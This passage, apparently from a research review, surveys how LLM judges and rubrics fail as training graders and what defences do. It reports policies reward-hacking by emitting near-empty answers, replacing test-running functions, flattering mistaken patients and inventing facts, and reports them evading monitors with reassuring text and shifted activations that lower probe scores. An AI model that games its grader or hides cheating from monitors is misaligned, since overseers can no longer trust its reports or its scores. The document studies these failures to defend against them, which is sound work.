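Recall doesn't carry over reliably either. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of 26 harmful responses from Llama-3, mostly fake news and fake reviews, for a recall of 38%, compared with 97% in Gao's test. The study used one attack on both Llama-2 and Llama-3, and people judged 4.2% and 5.0% of their responses harmful, respectively. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer, with rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3. OpenAI's moderation model reversed the ranking, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, largely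 because the moderation model flagged some of Llama-3's refusals.

Large differences are more trustworthy. All eight judges in that study scored one attack as far stronger than another, with gaps ranging from 58 to 91 percentage points. A published fall in attack success from 90% to 10% is therefore likely to reflect a real improvement if the same judge scored both results and the defence didn't change the style of the answers. A difference of a few points between two models means little without human labels. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

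### Defences and what they cost

**Input cleaning** removes or disrupts suspicious text before the judge reads it. Vo and colleagues used a model to find and delete planted text, which cut GPT-OSS-20B's false-positive rate under English commands from 69% to 25%, close to its rate without an attack. Planted content was harder to remove than commands, because a passage that mentions the search topic looks much like an honest one. Even after cleaning, distracting passages raised Qwen3-32B's rate from 26% without an attack to as high as 35%. The cleaner also sometimes deleted or changed legitimate text. In the payment case, it might remove the sentence about new bank details, which the reviewer needs to see.

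Li, Xu and colleagues tried a cruder method that splits the answer into unusual tokens. It cut the average attack success rate on the judge Openchat-3.5 from about 60% to 17%, but their combined attack still worked every time. They cite earlier evidence that this method can make a model worse at handling ordinary text. Putting markers around the answer, which protected some assistants from false memories, did not change the average attack success rate on this judge.

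**Separate detectors** are meant to spot manipulated answers so the system can reject them. In the same study, filters that looked for unpredictable text did no better than chance. A language model used as a detector caught 65% of manipulated answers, but it also flagged a third of the clean ones and added a model call for every answer. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks evaded individual filters 32% to 67% of the time, and a combination of three filters 19% to 42% of the time.

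A panel of judges was a more effective defence. Attacks succeeded 33% to 48% of the time against a panel of three models with the same architecture, and 10% to 19% of the time against a panel of seven with different architectures. The larger panel needs seven judgements for every answer, and an attacker who optimises against the whole panel might succeed more often.

**Revising the judge's prompt** takes little effort and can work very well. Zhou and colleagues cut GPT-4o-mini's worst flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7% with a shorter prompt containing instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content. The original prompt already included a warning that an answer could begin with a refusal and still be harmful, so a sensible-looking instruction doesn't guarantee robustness. The new prompt may have slightly increased errors on real refusals. Among refusals with an added lecture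 about danger, the share that the judge wrongly called unsafe rose from 0.4% to 2.3%.

A prompt that makes attacks less successful on one judge model can make them more successful on another. Li, Xu and colleagues used an automated search to improve a standard prompt, and average attack success on Mistral-7B fell from 62% to 18%. On Openchat-3.5, the model they had used for the search, attack success rose from 2% to 6% according to their results table, although their text describes an improvement. A firm that changes its reviewer's model should therefore test the prompt again.

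**Human-labelled checks** show how far to trust the judge, though they don't stop an attack. Gao recommends that researchers label a sample of their own data, publish the judge's precision and recall on it, and run at least one attack that leaves the harmful content unchanged. A second automatic check can reduce the labelling needed. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) took a tool that scans models for weaknesses and added a second check in the categories where the tool's judges disagreed, which raised its reliability from 72% to 89%.

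The main drawback is the labour required. With a precision of about 80%, 100 labelled responses give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Measuring recall takes more work, because people also have to look for harm among the responses the judge called harmless, where it may be rare. People make mistakes too, as the refusal sentences in Gao's test showed, so at least some responses need a second reader.

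## Training experiments in which a model exploits its grader

Testing a judge on a fixed set of inputs does not show which of its errors a model trained on its verdicts will learn to exploit.

### How verdicts train a model

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, a grader gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make highly rewarded responses more likely. If the task has a checkable answer, the grader can be an ordinary program, but it may reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers rejected 14% of correct answers, typically for this reason, although more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Developers therefore often use a language model as the grader. It compares the response with a reference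 answer or, on open-ended tasks, scores it against a list of criteria.

Many of the experiments use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. One training step works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, say eight, to each of a batch of prompts.
2. The judge gives each response a reward, for example 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't.
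3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm changes the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger change.

Suppose the clerk's firm trains its agent this way, and the agent writes eight plans for paying one invoice. If the reviewer accepts four, each of those has an advantage of about 0.94, regardless of why it passed, and each of the others has about −0.94. If the reviewer accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the invoice has no effect on training.

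### A run that ended in near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were using REINFORCE to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which had the reference answers. During the run, the trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses were the same two-word phrase announcing that its reasoning would follow, with nothing after it. The judge accepted about 90% of all the responses.

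The researchers then tested other judges with ten near-empty responses on five sets of questions, ranging from school arithmetic to general reasoning. Some responses were a blank or a single punctuation mark, and others were stock openings in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate, and its rate for the worst combination of response and question set:

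| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to check answers) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The averages combine very different acceptance rates. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted under 1% of the near-empty responses on one general set but 28% on a set of olympiad-level problems.

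Larger models weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate was lowest for the smallest model, whose verdicts barely agreed with people's. It rose for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. In line with this explanation, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on one set of general reasoning questions. A judge often needs to see the question for such tasks, so this remedy mainly suits mathematics.

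### Voting and longer reasoning

Developers commonly try to improve a judge by having it reason step by step or by taking a majority vote over several verdicts. Zhao and colleagues combined the two, taking five verdicts per response. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 67% to 51%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 40%. The effect also depended on the subject. For Llama-3-8B, the rate on olympiad-level problems fell from 82% to about 8%, while for Qwen2.5-7B the rate on school arithmetic rose from 13% to 88%.

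Majority voting reduces an error only if the judge makes it less than half the time. If a judge accepts an empty answer with probability 0.3 on each independent attempt, a majority of five accepts it 16% of the time. At 0.6, the majority accepts it 68% of the time. The experiment changed the prompt and the number of votes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Huang and colleagues found that judges that write out their reasoning were easier to fool than xVerify, a judge trained to give only a verdict. They suggest that planted text can steer the reasoning before the judge reaches a decision. In a GRPO run with xVerify as part of the grader, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given. This is good evidence that xVerify resists exploitation on mathematics, but it also had special training, so its short output may not be the main reason.

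### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues also retrained a judge to reject near-empty answers. They added 20,000 new responses to an existing set of 160,000 graded ones. Each new response consisted of only the first sentence of a solution by GPT-4o mini, and they labelled all of them incorrect. Such sentences usually restate the task without making progress on it. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new data.

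The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge, Master-RM, had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a worst case of 2.9%. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the same as GPT-4o's. Most of the improvement came from the original data, since a judge trained on the 160,000 graded responses alone had an average rate of 1.1%. The new examples mattered most for the worst case, which they reduced from 11.5%.

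*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later found some remaining weaknesses in Master-RM, using a large pool of short strings from an automated search. Master-RM accepted at least one string on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the question set. This is a severe test, because a single success among all the strings counts, and each string replaced the whole answer. None of the strings worked when added to the end of a wrong solution instead.

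Li and colleagues also tested whether retraining a judge protects a training run. They used GRPO to train a small policy on competition mathematics in ten runs, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers among the 8,000 that the policy wrote. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on school arithmetic. Most of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. With the judge retrained on strings from their search, no run collapsed on either set, and the average number of wrongly accepted answers in the competition runs fell from 655 to 42. Answers still shrank to under 30 words in two of those ten runs, but they earned few false rewards.

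The policy had only half a billion parameters. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the original judge wrongly accepted between 96 and 191 answers per run, but none of the runs met the definition of collapse.

A judge that does well on a fixed test can still fail in training. General-Verifier resisted almost all the strings in the search by Li and colleagues, and no more than 4% of questions in any set were vulnerable to even one of them. Yet all five training runs that used it as the grader collapsed. The policy wrote solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge made up the missing answers and approved them, an error that the strings in the fixed test had not revealed.

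Newer judges accept fewer near-empty answers, but some can still be fooled. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two open-weight judges released in 2026 with 14 worthless responses on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each response on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a response consisting of a single symbol on 85% of problems, but rejected the others almost every time.

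### Which flaw a policy finds

A flaw like that does no harm in training if the policy never writes the symbol. Huang and colleagues had already seen a case where a judge's measured flaws did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. They ran GRPO with two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which ruled on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning had raised the share of correct answers that one version recognised from 49% to 62%. From about step 450, the policy trained with that version earned rewards by writing single symbols or gibberish. The other version was not exploited, even though it had accepted meaningless symbols in 24% of fixed tests, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version.

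To explain such cases, Lyu and colleagues combine the judge's errors with the policy's habits. They define a pattern's *exposure* as

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern (its *propensity*), and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern. The result is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern can expect to earn per step at the start of training.

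Suppose a training step has 256 responses, and the judge accepts a lone symbol 63% of the time. If the policy writes the symbol in 4% of its responses, the exposure is $256 \times 0.04 \times 0.63 \approx 6.5$ rewarded responses per step. If it does so in only 0.3%, the exposure is about 0.5, so the policy earns a reward for the symbol only about once every two steps, even though the judge is equally flawed. In the main experiment, the lowest exposure of any pattern that the policy went on to exploit was 1.92.

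That experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the policy, with problems that have whole-number answers. The untrained policy hardly ever produced any of the 14 patterns (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every dose. This let them vary propensity without changing the judge. They then measured propensities and false-positive rates, and recorded the exposure of every pattern before GRPO began.

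The experiment included 36 main runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited when judge-accepted wrong answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six, and the one with the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, the first pattern was highest on neither of these two measures.

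The false-positive rate alone still separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones well across 24 of the runs, with an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Measuring propensity mainly helped identify which pattern would come first. The judge's ordinary accuracy did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.379.

Exposure also explains why the more accurate of two versions of one judge was exploited more often. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both versions. The more accurate version accepted the single symbol on 63% of problems and a stock opening on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the less accurate one. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate version in all three runs and the less accurate version in one, the only run where its highest exposure was above 1.92.

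### Timing, patches and takeovers

In the main runs, exploitation began sooner when exposure was higher. The fitted relationship is close to

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}},$$

where $t$ is the training step and $x$ is the exposure. An exposure of 6.5 gives a start at about step 41, and 1.92 gives about step 144. For an exposure of 0.5, the formula gives roughly step 570, long after the runs had ended. So 1.92 is not a safe limit for longer training, although an extrapolation this far is only a rough guide.

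The researchers tested the idea further in ten runs, recording their predictions in advance. In six of them, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the model would exploit one pattern first, and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model exploited first and a range of steps in which exploitation would begin.

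The other four runs simulated a patch by automatically rejecting one pattern. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. Blocking the pattern exploited first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and the policy then exploited a different pattern. If the firm taught its reviewer to reject one suspicious sentence, its agent might soon use another.

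Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens after the first pattern becomes dominant. In three of the two-pattern runs, the second pattern later replaced the first, although its exposure before training had been only 0.89 to 1.46. The judge accepted the second pattern more often. Once nearly every response follows one pattern, another can spread only if it passes more often, so its false-positive rate matters more than it did at the start.

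### Why difficulty matters

In the main runs, exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Some patterns on the easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted the patterns at the same rate, 14.7%, on both kinds of problem.

The difference comes from how GRPO calculates the advantage. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses to a prompt, each accepted response has an advantage of

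$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

A passing answer has an advantage of 2.47 when it is the only one of the eight to pass ($q = 1/8$), and 0.54 when six pass ($q = 6/8$). A worthless answer that passes therefore has a larger effect on the weights on a hard problem, where it may be the only accepted answer in its group, than on an easy one, where several correct answers also pass. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

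Rejected exploits matter too, because they have a negative advantage. On average, a pattern's advantage is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

so a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. Take the symbol that passes 63% of the time. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of responses, the expression is about 1.03. On easy problems, where it accepts about 64%, the value is slightly below zero, and training has no reason to favour the symbol over an honest attempt. A pattern that passes 90% of the time would still gain on easy problems, though more slowly.

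The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the training with hard and easy problems from a single source. Difficulty is a convincing explanation because the formula predicts the effect, but the experiment doesn't completely isolate difficulty.

The study has other limits. It used one small policy and one kind of mathematics, and the 12 exploited runs began from three versions of that policy. The planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The policies in the experiments by Zhao, Huang and Li and their colleagues did find near-empty answers without any planting, so the behaviour is not an artefact of planting. It remains uncertain how well exposure predicts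 the exploits of a larger model, which might discover patterns that nobody thought to measure.

### Wrong answers that look right

Training can also produce wrong answers that are much harder for a reader to spot than empty ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school arithmetic problems and judge its own answers without a reference. Zhou trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely. The preferred response was the one that the model had accepted as judge. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

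The newly accepted errors were neatly presented solutions with wrong arithmetic rather than empty or padded answers, and on average they were shorter than the errors that had passed before training. In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the reference instead. Accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's leniency did not change, so the inflation came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward.

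Other companies' models had the same weakness. Training against the Qwen judge raised the share of wrong answers that Gemma-3-12B accepted from 76% to 92%, and the share that Llama-3.1-8B accepted from 48% to 57%. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, they accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. Their errors were already correlated, and training produced more answers that all three misjudged. Using the unanimous verdict as the reward did not solve the problem either.

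The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the gap can be large only when the policy is often wrong. In the main experiment, Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without showing its working, and the gap reached 74 percentage points. When the model could reason first, its accuracy started at 84%, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. The 74-point gap is therefore close to a worst case and is most relevant to tasks at which a model usually fails.

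The judge's false-positive rate fell from 72% to 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer. Only telling it to recompute the solution did not have this effect. When the commit-first judge's verdicts were the training reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the policy had got wrong, whereas the firm's reviewer cannot work out a supplier's bank details by reasoning. It would have to look them up in the firm's own records before reading the plan.

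### Grading with a rubric

Many tasks have no single right answer, so developers give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The reward is typically the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. A rubric for payment plans might give points for matching the invoice to the purchase order and for confirming the bank details.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues, who added known biases to a judge's score, show which habits a policy picks up. They rewarded one of four features in each run, on either instruction-following tasks or medical questions. The table gives the step at which hacking began:

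| Feature that earned a bonus | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Warm or reassuring phrases | None seen | 68 |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed three-part format | 301 | None seen |

Each feature earned the same bonus, so the size of the reward cannot explain the differences in timing. Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise spread most slowly, and its odds of appearing in a good answer were only a little over half its odds of appearing in a poor one. For the features that spread sooner, the odds were closer to equal. Training for quality was making poor answers less common, which probably held self-praise back at first. Only six runs showed hacking, so this pattern is plausible but not established.

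The three-part format also spread slowly once hacking had begun. When directly asked, the policy could produce it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A bias may therefore do less damage if it takes skill to exploit, though a more capable model would exploit it more easily.

The researchers dated the start of hacking to the training step at which the biased score had diverged from the ordinary score and the rewarded feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. For most runs the combinations gave similar steps, but for the three-part format they ranged from step 301 to step 443.

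This method requires knowing the judge's biases, so Wang and colleagues also tested an AI agent that saw only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores. The agent compared early answers with later ones, and its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each sampled step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

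Hacking also made the model worse at its task. After learning to praise its own medical answers, it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, down from 42.8 before training. A model trained without the added bias scored 47.4.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges' natural errors instead of adding artificial ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they measured how much of the credit on criteria the policy had just begun to satisfy, according to the judge, was unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models.

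With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The panel can make mistakes, but HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. Under the weak judge they peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain, while under the stronger judge they kept improving until training ended.

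The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, such as checking the amount but not the account number, when it only implied what was required, or when it made a related point instead. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel, which is how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when it can see the rubric. In every run, this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it.

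A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve everything. After training with it, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, which is mostly what the rubrics gave points for, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A payment rubric with a point for every check mentioned could have the same effect, because an agent can add checks to its plan without getting the payment right.

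## Training experiments that try to prevent reward hacking

Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a strong judge can't make up for a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Retraining the judge to reject near-empty answers can't make up for it either. Other researchers have therefore tried to improve the rubric, add a monitor that looks for cheating during training, or reward the model separately for admitting that it cheated.

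### Testing a rubric before training on it

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model write the rubric. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether such rubrics reward dishonest answers. Each of their 169 main tasks supplies a few documents and a question that presses for a conclusion the documents can't support. An honest answer has to explain why there is no such conclusion. The test has four steps:

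1. A model reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric worth 100 points.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer that should score as highly as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one that the researchers prepared.
4. Claude Opus 5 compares the attacking answer with a certificate, a list of the claims that the documents do and do not allow. The model that wrote the rubric never sees the certificate.

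A rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One task asked for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, using documents that reported no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, reasoning that no trials meant zero probability. The attacking answer gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents contained no such probability, scored 36. Haiku, the judge, had applied the rubric as written, so a better judge would have made the same mistake.

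The clerk's firm could easily write a rubric like this. Suppose the firm asks the agent whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine, and the only evidence is the supplier's email. A rubric that gives points for a clear yes or no would penalise the only honest answer, which is that the email isn't enough to tell.

Qin and colleagues compared rubrics by eleven models on 150 of the tasks. The attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate, and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. On 45 tasks that at least two of three reference models had already failed, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. The attacker never exploited rubrics that followed the certificates on these tasks, so the tasks can be graded safely, but only by someone who already knows where the trap is.

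Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less than one might expect. On the 45 hard tasks, exploitation fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it would not remain significant after correcting for testing three models.

The rates also depend heavily on the model that does the final check. Qin and colleagues held 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and the scores fixed and changed only that model. Measured exploitation was 33% with Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two models flagged every answer that Opus 5 flagged, so the main results, which used Opus 5 for the final check, may well be too low. But all three models used the same certificates, so their agreement doesn't prove that the flagged answers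 were dishonest. An audit also found that some of the supposedly honest reference answers left out things the certificates required. The top of the ranking is also uncertain, because Opus 5 was the attacker, the final check and the top-ranked rubric author.

These rates do not predict how often a training run would go wrong. The attacker could read the rubric, but a policy usually sees only its scores. The work on exposure showed that a flaw matters in training only if the policy's answers trigger it often enough.

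### Attacking a rubric and repairing it

The same kind of attack can improve a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that searches for poor answers that get full marks and revises the rubric until they lose marks. The reward $s(y)$ for an answer $y$ is the share of the rubric's equally weighted criteria that it meets.

In each round, an attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion despite a serious defect, and identifies the defect. A grading model checks that $s(y) = 1$, and a quality judge checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse. If both checks succeed, another model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the answer now scores below 1 and a reviewer confirms that the revised rubric keeps the sound criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without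 an accepted revision.

Suppose the firm's rubric requires the plan to confirm the bank details. An attacker could write a plan that meets this criterion by phoning the number in the supplier's email, which a thief would answer. The repaired criterion might require calling a number from the firm's own records.

Yang and colleagues tested rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. They measured accuracy as how often a rubric gave the better answer the higher score, with ties counting half. Average accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote in one go, 74.0% for the best existing method, and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric on one group of tests), so the gain did not come from making rubrics longer.

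Writing out a bad answer was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, little better than with no repair, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. A model merely asked to criticise its own rubric may add requirements that penalise good answers, whereas a concrete answer gives the other models something to check.

Yang and colleagues then used rubrics for 2,000 user queries to train three small Qwen models with GRPO. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. The size of the benefit varied a lot. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval, after a correction for length:

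| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.6% | 40.0% |
| Written in one go | 18.2% | 41.7% |
| Best existing method | 22.8% | 42.2% |
| RubricArmor | 24.3% | 42.4% |

Repairing the rubrics added less than one percentage point for the stronger model. Stronger rubric writers also gained less on some tests. On JudgeBench, one of the collections of paired answers, repair raised Flash-Lite's accuracy by 11.5 points but GLM-5.1's by only 0.9.

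These results measure the quality of the trained model's answers, not how often it exploited its rubric. Yang and colleagues call the lead under length correction indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which is fair because padding is only one way to exploit a rubric. The method's main weakness is that one language model serves as attacker, quality judge and repairer. If that model treats an absence of trials as zero probability, it will miss the defect in the ivermectin answer, and the rubric will keep rewarding that answer. A quality judge that flags a nonexistent defect can also make a good rubric worse.

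### Adding a monitor to training

A repaired rubric stays the same while the policy changes. Developers can also run a monitor during training, a separate check that looks for cheating and acts when it finds some. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested monitors on three tasks that Qwen3-4B learned to hack without any prompting or preparation:

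| Task | What earned a reward | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Solving programming problems | Passing the tests, with a little for code that compiles | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
| Answering patients who suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time | 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer, or 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient | Agreeing with the patient |
| Writing short biographies | Number of facts, share of them that are true, and overall quality | Inventing facts |

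The researchers compared two kinds of monitor. One was a judge, Qwen3-235B, which read the policy's response. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations (the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text). They trained the probes on examples from other tasks. They set each monitor to flag about 5% of honest responses in a test set, and subtracted a penalty from the reward of every flagged response. They ran each set-up ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

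On the programming task, every run without a monitor ended in reward hacking, and most runs with a penalty from a judge or probe did too. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking when hacked responses outnumber correct ones, or when the number of correct responses falls below half of what it was before training.

Low accuracy was not the main reason for the failures. The researchers also simulated monitors by taking the correct verdict and reversing it at random in a fixed share of cases. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

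Some arithmetic shows why random errors are less harmful. A response earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and suppose the penalty is also 3. If a monitor is right with probability $a$, a hack earns $3.5 - 3a$ on average. An honest attempt that compiles and solves the problem with probability $p$ earns $0.5 + 3p - 3(1-a)$, since the monitor wrongly penalises a share $1-a$ of honest attempts. Honesty therefore pays better when

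$$a > 1 - \frac{p}{2}.$$

In these runs, the policy could solve about 35% of the problems when hacking took off, so the monitor had to be right about 83% of the time for honest attempts to earn more than hacks. At 90% accuracy, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25, according to Wong and colleagues. If the monitor's errors are random, every hack has the same 90% chance of being caught. But a real monitor errs on particular kinds of response, so the policy can shift towards hacks that the monitor catches much less often.

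### How the policy avoids detection

Training against a monitor rewards a policy for not being flagged, which it can achieve by no longer cheating or by cheating in a way that the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues found two forms of this evasion in the runs with probes. First, the policy settled on hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. Later, once hacking was common, the policy's activations changed so that the probe scored the same text lower than it did with the original model's activations, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second form is more worrying because it can't be seen in the text and could mislead other tools that read activations.

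With the judge as monitor, hacks increasingly came with reassuring text. A block of explanation followed 29% of them, and 21% printed labelled test cases, compared with 5% for each in runs without a monitor. The judge was slightly more likely to miss hacks with these features, but the correlations (about −0.03) were too small to explain much of its failure. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Accuracy also fell by 30% to 34% for three judges that had played no part in training, so a second judge brought in afterwards would have missed many of the same hacks.

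The choice of judge still mattered, even though four judges did about equally well on a fixed test before training. The more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. The trained policy solved 19.4% of the test problems without reward hacking when GLM 5.1 was the judge, compared with 12.7% when Qwen3-235B was. Reasoning before the verdict helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training. Longer reasoning was also unreliable for judges of near-empty answers.

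Probes trained on hacks from the task itself did better, largely suppressing hacking even in new runs with the data in a different order. In those runs, however, the policy's activations still shifted by 0.32, about as much as with the ordinary probe. The shift was absent only when the researchers repeated the exact runs that had supplied the probe's examples, and a developer can rarely run the same training twice. A lack of visible hacking evidently doesn't prove that the policy has learned no evasion.

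### Which response to a detected hack works

Wong and colleagues compared three ways to handle responses that a monitor flags: a penalty that grows with the monitor's score, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and *screening*, which drops flagged responses from training without penalising them. They also varied the size of the penalty and how readily the monitor flagged responses.

Weak penalties did nothing to prevent hacking. The policy didn't need to evade them, because hacking still increased its reward even after the penalty. Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking more often, but with probes they also produced larger shifts in the activations. In the most extreme setting, a growing penalty at twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended with a policy that answered almost every problem wrongly. These policies had become so good at lowering the probe's score that they no longer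 solved the problems.

Screening completely prevented the shift in activations, probably because the policy learns nothing from a dropped response and so is under less pressure to lower the probe's score. The policy still used hacks that the probe missed, and screening did not help when the monitor was a judge.

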